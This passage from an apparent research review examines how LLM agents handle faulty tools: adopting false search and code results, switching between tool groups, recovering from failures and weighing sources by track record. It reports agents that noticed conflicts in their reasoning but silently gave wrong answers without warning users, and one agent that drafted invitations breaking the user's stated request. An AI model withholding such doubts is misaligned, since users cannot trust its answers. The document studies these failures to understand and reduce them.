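| Code runner | Numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code runner | Numbers wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

An agent that resists one tool's errors may accept another's. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the smaller code-runner errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors. Muse and GPT-5.4-nano each solved roughly 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4% of the smaller code-runner errors.

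Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four frontier models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5). These models adopted plausible errors 49% to 59% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without search, the rate was 33% to 40%. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's rate on these questions runs from 14% to 55%.

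### Agents that doubt a result and still use it

Agents may notice an error and still adopt it. Nearly every model called the code runner more often when its output was false, which suggests that they detected a problem. Full reasoning is available for two Qwen models. In the code-runner runs where they adopted a plausible error, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and included the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. The conflict figures include doubts about rounding and formatting, so they overstate how often the models questioned the number itself. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4% of such runs, but its developer releases only summaries of its reasoning.

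The agents rarely told the user about these doubts. Across search and the code runner, 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning that the tool might be wrong. Muse Glimmer-30B wrote about two thirds of those warnings.

Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on three models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers distinguished true from false code output almost perfectly, even in runs where the model had accepted the output. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the errors, though this does not show that the models used it.

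Agents may also give a false answer because they assume they must give an answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents faced with silent failures in web services answered wrongly about 70% of the time, even after a warning about the result. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. The prompt had no effect when the agents had no evidence of a fault.

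### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried to get six of the models they tested to adopt plausible errors less often. In one of their prompts, they told the agents to verify a result by other means if it conflicted with what they knew. The adoption rate fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for errors from search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code runner. When the tools returned correct results, the agents' accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

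Another prompt instructed the agents to compare each result with their own knowledge before answering. It further lowered adoption of wrong answers, to 67.6% for search and 29.3% for the sub-agent, but reduced accuracy when those tools were right. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%, perhaps because it searched less often.

Reliability labels had a smaller effect. When told to consider the labels, the models adopted 70.3% of plausible search errors marked "Low" and 74.9% of those marked "High". The labels made no clear difference without that instruction.

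Additional training did not reliably help either. Training Gemma-4-31B on successful runs with correct search results produced the largest reduction in adoption of false results, 6.1 percentage points, but the model's accuracy with correct results also fell by 7.2 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful examples, including some that resisted false results, raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%.

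### When a misleading tool is worse than no tool

*Don't Blindly Trust It* tests whether an agent would have done better without the tool, which adoption rates do not show. It keeps the agent's instructions and available actions the same and changes only whether the tool returns correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. With no evidence, the agent has to rely on its own knowledge.

The main task, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from several pages. Answers are scored from 0 to 100 by how closely their words match the correct answer. The other two tasks are judging factual claims and solving school mathematics problems with a calculator, both scored by percentage correct.

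| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

These scores give a rough idea of how often a tool can fail before the agent is better off without it. If search misleads Qwen2.5-7B on a fraction q of the HotpotQA questions, its average score is 44.8 − 40.1q, which is lower than its score without evidence when q is above 0.56. For GPT-4o the threshold is only 0.21, because it already knew more of the answers. A tool therefore has to be more reliable to help an agent that already knows more.

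The calculation assumes that once a tool fails on a question, it keeps failing until the agent answers. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 without evidence.

The low scores also do not prove that the agents believed the misleading pages. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight permitted steps, so it may often have kept looking for better evidence until it had no steps left. It could have noticed that the pages were misleading and still failed to answer from its own knowledge.

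A warning that the tool might be unreliable improved HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The experimenters also ran each search twice and discarded results that did not match. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, this check let through no misleading results. With half the results corrupted, it raised the success rate by 26.7 percentage points on questions the model could answer without evidence. On the other questions, the rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. The check worked well because the simulated errors varied between searches. A real search tool with a wrong date in its index would probably return the same date both times, and the check would miss it.

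### Is it a mistake to believe the tool?

The agents in these experiments had no record of the tool failing, and tools usually work. Suppose an agent's memory is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and its search tool on 95%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, either search is right and memory is wrong (0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38) or the reverse (0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03), so siding with search is correct about 93% of the time (0.38/0.41). On open questions, the two can disagree when both are wrong, but siding with search is still correct at least 88% of the time.

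Yang and colleagues' models were in a similar position. They answered 54.7% of the search questions correctly from memory, while the six models in the prompt experiments averaged 94.2% when the search results were correct. Real results are sometimes wrong, so the true advantage of searching is smaller but probably still large.

This objection still applies to the override rate. The rate covers only questions where the model's memory was right, but the agent doesn't know which questions those are. An agent that always accepted the answers of a 95% reliable search tool would have an override rate of 100% in this experiment, yet in ordinary use it would be right much more often than an agent that trusted its memory.

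Deferring to search is harder to defend when the agent has good reason to be confident. If its memory is 99% reliable on a yes-or-no question and the source is 95% reliable, the agent should trust its memory, which will be right in about 84% of conflicts. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. Search results also overrode the models' memory about as often for facts that never change (53.9%) as for facts that change quickly (56.1%), even though memory is more reliable for the first kind. But Yang and colleagues did not measure how confident the models were on each question, so the number of unjustified overrides is unknown.

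Accepting an answer of the wrong type, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor, is a clear mistake, however reliable the search tool usually is. The 12.6% adoption rate for answers to other questions does not measure this mistake exactly, since some of those answers could have been of the right type. Accepting an impossible number, such as 54543 for a year, is also a clear mistake. Accepting an invented name is easier to excuse, because an unfamiliar name could belong to someone who took office recently.

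A code runner's usual reliability also doesn't excuse accepting its wrong answers to simple arithmetic, though this problem is smaller than the averages suggest. A code runner almost never gets a sum wrong, so a model that is right 93% of the time should normally defer to it. But a model can check an addition step by step, and it can tell without calculating that the product of two positive numbers isn't negative. With errors of up to a factor of 2, models adopted 13.0% of false sums and 14.7% of results with the wrong sign. Five of the 14 models adopted no false sums, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 53.3%. The 57.1% adoption rate for logarithms is weaker evidence of a mistake, because logarithms are much harder to check.

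The six models adopted the code runner's false numbers 40.2% of the time, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers and the models had no tool. A code runner deserves more trust than a user's unexplained figure, and having no tool may have prompted the models to do the calculation themselves. Even so, the result shows that the models could have corrected most of the errors.

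In the sub-agent results, the agent adopted false main claims 55.4% of the time for papers published after its training and 24.0% of the time for well-known older papers. It had nothing to compare the summaries of the newer papers with, so the higher rate is not evidence of poor judgment. Among the older papers, one altered summary said that *Attention Is All You Need* used convolution instead of attention, a claim the agent could have questioned from the title alone.

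The lack of warnings is hard to justify in any of these cases, because an agent that has already written down a conflicting value can tell the user about it, whichever answer it gives.

### What happens when failures repeat?

Adoption and override rates measure an agent's reliance on a given output. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *Don't Blindly Trust It* measured whether that reliance changed after repeated failures.

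Yang and colleagues gave the agents each question in a separate run. An agent could call the code runner several times on one question, but the experimenters applied the same factor every time. Repeating the calculation therefore gave the same wrong number, which could look like confirmation. The agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew, because the factor would have changed that number too.

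*Don't Blindly Trust It* compares one false result with a series of them on the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B, a false first result accounted for much of the damage. GPT-4o coped much better with a single false result but failed when the false results continued. With each one, an ideal learner would become more likely to conclude that the tool was broken and return to its own knowledge, so the tool's usual reliability is a weaker reason to trust it here. However, the experiment measured only whether the agent finally succeeded, so it does not show whether the agent trusted the tool less after each false result.

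The other two fault experiments do not fill this gap. In Kraishan's experiment, faults occurred only once per run. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, every retry would have returned partial or corrupted data, but in 91% of the runs with these faults, the agent repeated the call at most once.

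## Do agents switch tools after one stops working?

An agent can lower its reliance on a failing tool only if the tool fails more than once in the same episode. Ye's experiment is designed to produce repeated failures. The agent handles up to 90 similar requests in a row, and the set of working tools changes without notice during the run.

### A card-sorting test for agents

The experiment borrows from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s. A person sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number, and hears only whether each card went in the right place. Once the person has learned the rule, such as sorting by colour, the experimenter changes it without saying so. If the person keeps sorting by the old rule, psychologists call this a perseverative error.

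In Ye's version, the hidden rule determines which tools work. On each turn, a user asks the agent to find a time for a meeting and draft an invitation. The agent has 15 tools for finding a time, in three groups of five (A, B and C). All 15 take the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions, such as "calendar_lookup" and "slot_window_lookup". Only one group works at a time, and tools from the other two return only a failure marker. These failures are easy to notice and to trace to a tool, so the test mostly measures whether the agent revises its estimate of a tool's reliability and acts on it.

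Group A works for turns 1 to 15 and group B for turns 16 to 40. Ye then saves the run and continues it in three branches. In the first, A works again. In the second, C works for the first time. In the third, which is the control, B keeps working. After turn 65, the first two branches each split into three more, with A, B or C working until turn 90.

### Target share, accuracy and completion

Target share is the fraction of the agent's time-finding calls that go to the working group. Ye measures it separately for the turns after each scheduled change point, and multiplies the results to get set-shifting accuracy:

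Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Here s₁ is the target share after the first change point, s₂ is the share after the second, and so on. Task completion is the share of turns in which the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses all the required supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the invitation.

Two agents can have the same accuracy but complete different shares of their tasks. For example, if an agent calls the working group and one broken group once each on every turn, its target share is 0.5 after each of two changes. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it completes every task. Another agent calls only one group per turn. It always calls the working group after the first change, but on only a quarter of turns after the second. Its accuracy is also 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, but it fails three quarters of the tasks after the second change.

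Hedging, or calling several groups in case one fails, therefore lowers an agent's accuracy. It is harmless in this test because extra calls are free and a failed call is easy to ignore. With real tools, it can cause delays or use up a limited number of calls. Ye recommends reporting accuracy and completion separately.

### How four models responded

Ye ran each of four models 16 times. The table shows each model's target share, then its task completion, for turns 41 to 65.

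| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52, 98% | 0.52, 100% | 0.25, 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.86, 94% | 0.53, 75% | 0.40, 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.40, 100% | 0.82, 99% | 0.17, 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.70, 80% | 0.74, 74% | 0.23, 39% |

All four models completed the fewest tasks when C, which had never worked before, became the working group.

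DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually committed to one group, and in 12 of its 16 runs it was sending at least 80% of its calls to B just before turn 41. When it then failed to use C in those runs, it always went back to B, the classic perseverative error. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite behaved similarly in 10 runs.

Other DeepSeek runs stayed with A from the start. In one, the agent tried two A tools on turn 41 and wrote "All failed." It then took a time from a supporting tool that compares time zones and drafted an invitation for 1:30 p.m., although the user had asked for a morning meeting. It repeated this routine for the next 24 turns. The workaround let it produce a draft every time, which may have made the failed calls seem unimportant.

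MiMo-V2.5 mostly used a mixture of A and B. In one run, it responded to the change on turn 41 by calling twice as many A and B tools and never tried C. This problem differs from DeepSeek's because MiMo had rarely settled on B.

GPT-5.5 hedged by spreading its calls across tool groups. Its target share on C was low, but it still completed 87% of the tasks. However, it was slow to drop tools that didn't work. In the branch where B kept working, about half of its calls still went to groups that had failed on every call since turn 16. Its completion rate also fell to 69% when C started working after a return to A.

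Ye repeated a shorter version of the experiment in different agent software, running each of three models four times, and found the same differences between the models.

### Getting round a failure without remembering it

If South fails on question 5 and the agent uses North instead, the agent has worked around the failure. If it then tries South first again on question 6, it has not learned from the failure. Task completion doesn't measure the difference between working around a failure and learning from it, because a turn counts as complete however many broken tools the agent tried first.

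An agent that tried A, then B, then C on every turn until one worked, regardless of what happened on the previous turn, would complete every task. Its target share would be 1 when A works, 1/2 when B works and 1/3 when C works. Ye tested Claude Opus 4.8 in six further runs, and its target shares were 0.97 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.34 for C. It completed 99% of the tasks on C. GPT-5.5's shares in the other agent software were 0.82, 0.46 and 0.39.

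Ye interprets Claude's 0.97 as a clean return to A after A started working again. It could equally mean that Claude tried A first on every turn, a habit it could have formed in the first 15 turns, when only A worked. In a small check with GPT-5.5, Ye assigned the roles of A, B and C to different tools, and the group that had never worked before still had the lowest share. The order therefore seems to depend more on what happened early in the run than on the tools' names.

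These averages don't prove that either model followed a fixed order. The first call on each turn would be better evidence, since an agent that has learned from the last turn should start with the group that just worked.

### Telling agents when to switch

Ye also added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. The table compares eight runs per model with this instruction against the 16 without it. A missed turn is one in which the agent never called the working group after a change to C.

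| Model | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Missed turns without | Missed turns with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy rose sixfold, mostly because it stopped hedging, which the instruction explicitly discouraged. The drop in missed turns from 18% to zero is the improvement that matters to the user. DeepSeek's missed turns fell by more. In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek did carry a result over to later turns. It tried B, A and C on turn 41, found that C worked, and called only C on the turns that followed.

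Two of the models followed a switching rule when told to, but did not adopt one on their own. The rule is ideal for this test because the working group never fails, so a single failure proves that something has changed. It would do worse with tools that make occasional mistakes. Suppose an agent followed it with North (90% reliable) and South (60%), and found out after each question whether the answer was right. It would leave North after 10% of North's answers and South after 40% of South's. In the long run, it would use North for 80% of questions and get 84% right, compared with 90% if it always used North.

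Accuracy did not improve when Ye replaced the bare failure marker with a clearer message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy on one sequence of changes was 0.06 with the marker and 0.05 with the message, and DeepSeek's also barely changed. However, Ye did only four or five runs with the new message, and the word "temporarily" gives an agent some reason to try the same tool again.

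How the tools were described had a larger effect. In two other settings, software incidents and cloud storage, Ye presented the tool groups either as rival providers or as parts of one service. GPT-5.5 called all five cloud storage groups on every turn when they were parts of one service, and an average of 1.15 when they were rivals. DeepSeek's accuracy in the incident setting rose from 0.02 to 0.26 when the groups were rivals. Gemini also narrowed its choice of cloud storage groups, but often to one that didn't work, so its accuracy stayed close to zero. The low scores in the one-service condition are hard to count as mistakes, because the instructions told agents they needed every group for a complete view.

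The models that responded well to the switching instruction also scored higher on a general capability index, but four models are too few to establish a trend. The main results come from one simulated scheduling task in which tools either always work or always fail. Every agent also kept its full history, which long-running agents might not do.

### Recovering from a failure within one task

Other experiments test whether an agent can finish a task after a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. They ran each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. Each fault was either explicit (with an error message) or silent, and either temporary (affecting only the first call) or permanent. An agent can recover from a temporary fault by repeating the call. If the fault is permanent,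 the agent must switch to another tool, or stop if no other tool can do the job.

The recovery rates below are averages for nine models whose prompt warned that tools might fail and suggested how to respond. The other columns give the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed.

| Fault | Average recovery, with warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
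| None | – | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| Explicit, temporary | 81.4% | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | 38.1% | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 27.7% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Silent, permanent | 17.6% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

The agents were much better at repeating a call than at finding another way to do the task. The low rates for silent faults fit the earlier finding that agents often accept false results without noticing that they are false. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery.

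Some of these failures may come from ToolMaze's own software. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept all of them in the conversation. The model could then treat the skipped calls as if they had run.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, studied what agents do immediately after a failure. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks that remain solvable despite problems such as outdated documentation, crashes and conflicts between sources. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. After the first failed call, the agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Models that often repeated calls were not clearly better or worse overall, because repeating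 a call fixes only some problems.

Tian and colleagues investigated why agents failed by having five models retry the tasks they had failed from a sample of 200. A short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised the success rate by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without an explanation raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. So the agents could often fix a problem once they knew what it was. But the explanation may also have made the right fix obvious, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the difficulty comes from diagnosis.

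When tools fail at random, an agent that always repeats failed calls can look robust only because the faults happened to clear up. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by fixing in advance whether the original tool can still work, the agent has to switch, or no tool can do the job. It also added random faults to 40% of calls to working tools, up to a limit. Success rates fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

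*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests planning with tools that fail at random. The benchmark has 5,040 tasks and 30 tools, each of which works on about 80% of calls. Seven models completed an average of 51.4% of tasks within ten turns. The average rose to 62.1% when the prompt included a plan that the experimenters had computed to maximise the chance of success. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help (50.8%). Ao and colleagues report that giving models a flawed plan instead of the best one lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 5.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 40.1 points. If every tool is known to work 80% of the time, one failure is little evidence of which tool to use next, so repeating the call is often sensible.

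Switching is harder when the agent also has to find the alternative. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 shopping-related tasks with 1,665 tools, which the agents had to search for as they worked. Each task needed at least five tool calls. The experimenters then replaced some of the useful tools with ones that returned an error, returned a nonsensical value (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund) or did something slightly different from the original. With no tools replaced, GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks. It solved about 30% when only one route to the answer remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

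The agents in PlanBench-XL often failed even though they had already found a tool that could help. In the unsuccessful runs with replacements, a useful tool had already appeared in the search results before 71.1% of the calls that made no progress. The agents tended to choose tools from their most recent searches instead. When a tool silently returned a wrong value, they used that value in a later call 42.2% of the time, but they never used an error message this way.

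More attempts did not solve the problem either. When an agent gave a wrong final answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than 5 percentage points. In 80.6% of its failures with replaced tools, GPT-5.4 answered that it could not find the information, although its prompt stated that every task had a solution.

None of these benchmarks tests whether agents remember a failure for the next task. PlanBench-XL chooses which tools to replace separately for each task. In ToolMaze tasks with several equivalent tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so starting with a different tool would not avoid it. An agent could score perfectly on either benchmark even if it began every new task with a tool that had just failed.

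Chen and colleagues used software outside the model to carry information from one task to the next. After each task, the software updated a count of how often agents had recovered from each type of error with each tool, and added the resulting estimates to the next prompt. Together with a list of alternative tools and some recovery rules, these estimates raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 20.1% to 36.9% when tools failed. The software also used the benchmark's assessment of whether each task had succeeded, which an agent may not have in real use.

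### Failed attempts left in the context

To remember that a tool failed, an agent needs a record of the failure in its context, but that record may make its next attempt worse. Yang (2026) calls this context contamination and models it mathematically in *Why Retrying Fails*.

In the model, a task has T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failed attempt, the chance of an error at each step rises to ε₁, and later attempts succeed with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The probability of succeeding within K attempts is then:

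1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Suppose a task has ten steps and the error rate per step rises from 2% to 10% after a failed attempt. The first attempt succeeds 82% of the time and a second one 35% of the time, so the agent succeeds within two attempts 88% of the time. If clearing its context before the second attempt returned the error rate to 2%, it would succeed within two attempts 97% of the time.

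Yang proves that clearing the context always helps, but this follows directly from the assumption that a failed attempt raises the error rate. The paper's simulations draw their data from the same mathematical model, so they check the algebra but provide no evidence about real agents. The derivation of the best number of steps per attempt also contains a sign error, and the number it gives as best is actually the worst under Yang's approximation.

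The only evidence for contamination in a real agent comes from two published scores. The coding agent Verdent fixed 76.1% of a set of software problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, it would have fixed 98.6% within three. Yang chose the value of p₁ that makes the formula give 81.2%, so the fit is guaranteed and does not support the model.

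Differences in difficulty between problems could explain the same scores without contamination. If Verdent had a 94% chance per attempt of fixing each problem in 81.2% of the set, and no chance of fixing the rest, it would score 76% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang also reports scores for two agents that started each attempt with a fresh context, and they fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts, by 37 and 35 percentage points over five attempts. Yang attributes those gaps to differences in difficulty, but does not rule out the same explanation for Verdent.

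Experiments that change what the context contains provide better evidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors on a long series of simple steps when they can see their own earlier errors. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance considerably, though this works only when the task doesn't depend on older information. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect does not shrink with model size but disappears when models reason before they answer. This problem may therefore be smaller for current reasoning models.

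*Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the conversation. When models then answered wrongly, they chose a planted answer more than 75% of the time. Some of this would happen by chance, because several planted answers can cover most of the wrong options. *Recovery-Bench* started agents partway through attempts that had already failed, and found that the models that do best from a fresh start don't always recover best. GPT-5 did relatively poorly from a fresh start and much better at recovery.

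Most of this evidence concerns a model's own mistakes, but a failed tool call also contains information about the tool. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters responded when software kept the failed call in the conversation or removed it. In some conditions, a note described the failure and gave the next step, such as trying again or telling the user. When the software removed the failed call and left only the note, Llama models had severe trouble deciding when to stop. Keeping the call and adding the same note in a new message avoided this problem, although it was not the best option for every model.

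Woo and colleagues also cite an experiment on very small models in which retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats of the failed call. This makes sense if a model with no record of the failure would choose the same call again. Yang's model leaves out this drawback of clearing the context because it treats an earlier failure only as a source of new errors.

On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, keeping the call and adding the note raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Much of this gain may come from the advice in the note. The note disappeared after one turn, so the experiment does not show whether it would help an agent avoid the tool later.

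An agent could record what it learned from a failure without keeping the whole failed attempt. Systems such as *Sentry* (2026) try to do this by learning recovery rules from failures. In the bridge example, one line noting that South gave the wrong date on question 3 would be enough.

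## Do models give more weight to documents from sources with better records?

A note that South gave a wrong date helps only if the agent considers it the next time South disagrees with another source. Zhang and colleagues tested this step on its own by swapping two sources' written track records.

### Exchanging two track records

The experiment uses 500 fictional scenarios. In one of them, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. Suppose a trusted record places it in the upper cabinet at 10:00. One observer then reports that it is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower. Both reports rest on equally limited evidence, such as a photograph that shows only part of the binder's tag.

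The prompt also gives eight earlier cases for each observer, with the result of a trusted check. In one version, the "upper" observer was right in seven cases and the "lower" observer in four. The other version swaps these records and changes nothing else. The model then chooses the location that the evidence better supports at 14:00. In a separate request, it names the observer with the better record.

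The table gives results for eight of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. "Record swap" is the Δ described earlier, which measures how much a better record raises acceptance of a source's claim, in percentage points.

| Model | Better record identified | Record swap | Separate evidence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
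| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All eight models almost always identified the source with the better record, but the effect of that record on their choices ranged from none to complete reversal. Misidentifying the better source does not explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source in both versions, its swap effect was still 0.7 points.

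These differences would not have shown up in a test with known answers. When the prompt included another trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, each of the eight models answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

A model that can tell which observer has the better record may also not know the records themselves. Qwen3.5-27B never recognised a tie when both observers had the same record, and in a related test it gave both exact counts only 54.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 recognised only 4.3% of ties in which both observers had been right seven times, while GPT-6 Sol recognised 99% of ties.

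Some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may come from reasoning, because the Qwen models answered without written reasoning while the commercial models ran on their providers' own settings.

### Other influences on the models' choices

The last three columns of the table show the effects of other features of the evidence. "Separate evidence" is how much more often a model accepted a claim when two reports of it came from separate observations instead of one shared observation. "Event time" compares reports about 12:00, after the trusted record, with reports about 08:00, before it. "Text order" compares prompts that put the claim first with prompts that put it last, so a negative number means the model favoured whatever came last.

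Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by less than one point with the sources' records but by 43.7 points with the order of the text, which an ideal learner would ignore. GPT-6 Sol responded almost completely to event time and hardly at all to text order.

GPT-6 Sol's low score for separate evidence may not mean that it failed to allow for copying. In that test, both observers had been right either seven or four times out of eight. A source that is right half the time provides no useful evidence, so two independent ones provide none either. A source that is right seven times out of eight may be convincing alone. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended mainly on this difference in records, which shifted them by 94.3 points.

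GPT-5.4, by contrast, was influenced more by separate observations, which shifted its choices by 70.2 points, than by the observers' records, which shifted them by 10.9. The effect of separate observations was nearly as large when the observers' records were no better than chance, so GPT-5.4 often accepted a claim because two unreliable observers had made it independently.

### What should a model choose when only the records differ?

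Zhang and colleagues count neither answer in the swap test as correct, because the scenarios do not establish the true location. An ideal learner provides a standard for comparison. With a uniform prior, it would estimate an observer's reliability at 0.8 after seven right answers out of eight, and at 0.5 after four out of eight. It would therefore give the weaker observer's report no weight and put the probability that the better observer is right at 0.8.

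Leaving aside the trusted 10:00 record, an ideal learner would side with the better observer every time, giving a swap effect of 100 points. Doing so in only 80% of cases would be worse, because the learner would probably be wrong each time it chose the weaker observer. Claude Opus 4.7's swap effect of 33 points therefore can't be explained as a proportionate response to a modest difference in reliability.

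The 10:00 record complicates this, because a learner that thinks binders rarely move has a reason to choose the upper cabinet whichever observer has the better record. A report from the better observer multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. So if the "lower" observer has the better record, the learner should choose the lower cabinet only if it had thought the binder less than 80% likely to have stayed where it was. A learner that was 90% sure the binder had stayed would choose the upper cabinet in both versions, so its swap effect would be zero.

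The partly hidden tag weakens the reports further, because the photograph may show a different binder, and a report on a different binder is no evidence about this one. If there is a 50% chance that the binder is different, the better observer's reliability on the question falls from 0.8 to 0.65. The learner should then stay with the upper cabinet if it was more than 65% sure that the binder had not moved.

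A low swap effect therefore doesn't prove that a model made a mistake. But a strong belief that things stay put is unlikely to explain the Qwen models' results, since their choices shifted by 44 to 70 points when reports described a later time than the trusted record. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeating facts already in the prompt changed how two of the Qwen models responded to the records, whereas an ideal learner would have used those facts the first time.

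### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt with three Qwen models. The first was a paragraph restating the relevant facts about the sources, their records and the evidence. The second put the same facts in an evidence ledger, organised by source. The third combined the ledger with instructions to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to decide by text order alone. The fourth was irrelevant text about as long as the ledger.

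The table shows the record-swap effect, in percentage points, over all 500 scenarios.

| Model | Original prompt | Irrelevant text | Restated facts | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts just before the question made the two larger models use the records more. Organising the facts in a ledger made no clear further difference, but the rule added another 39 to 47 points. Because the rule mentions past reliability, this gain shows that the models could use the records when told to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

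The additions had side effects. Irrelevant text alone reduced Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points but raised Qwen3.5-9B's from 16.7 to 34.9. The rule also reduced Qwen3.5-27B's response to event time by 11.8 points compared with the ledger alone. Reminders did not help every model. In a related test, Qwen3.8-27B's swap effect stayed at zero after Zhang and colleagues added the exact number of correct reports for each source.

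### What a written record can show about learning

The swap test shows whether a source's record affects a model's reliance on that source. Like any test with a described history, it covers only revision and action, and leaves out noticing and attribution. Zhang and colleagues always compared seven right answers with four, so the test does not show whether a model's reliance grows as the evidence accumulates.

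Other experiments show that models can respond to degrees of reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The prompt then included a wrong answer attributed to a source, along with the percentage of earlier questions the source had got right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as that percentage rose.

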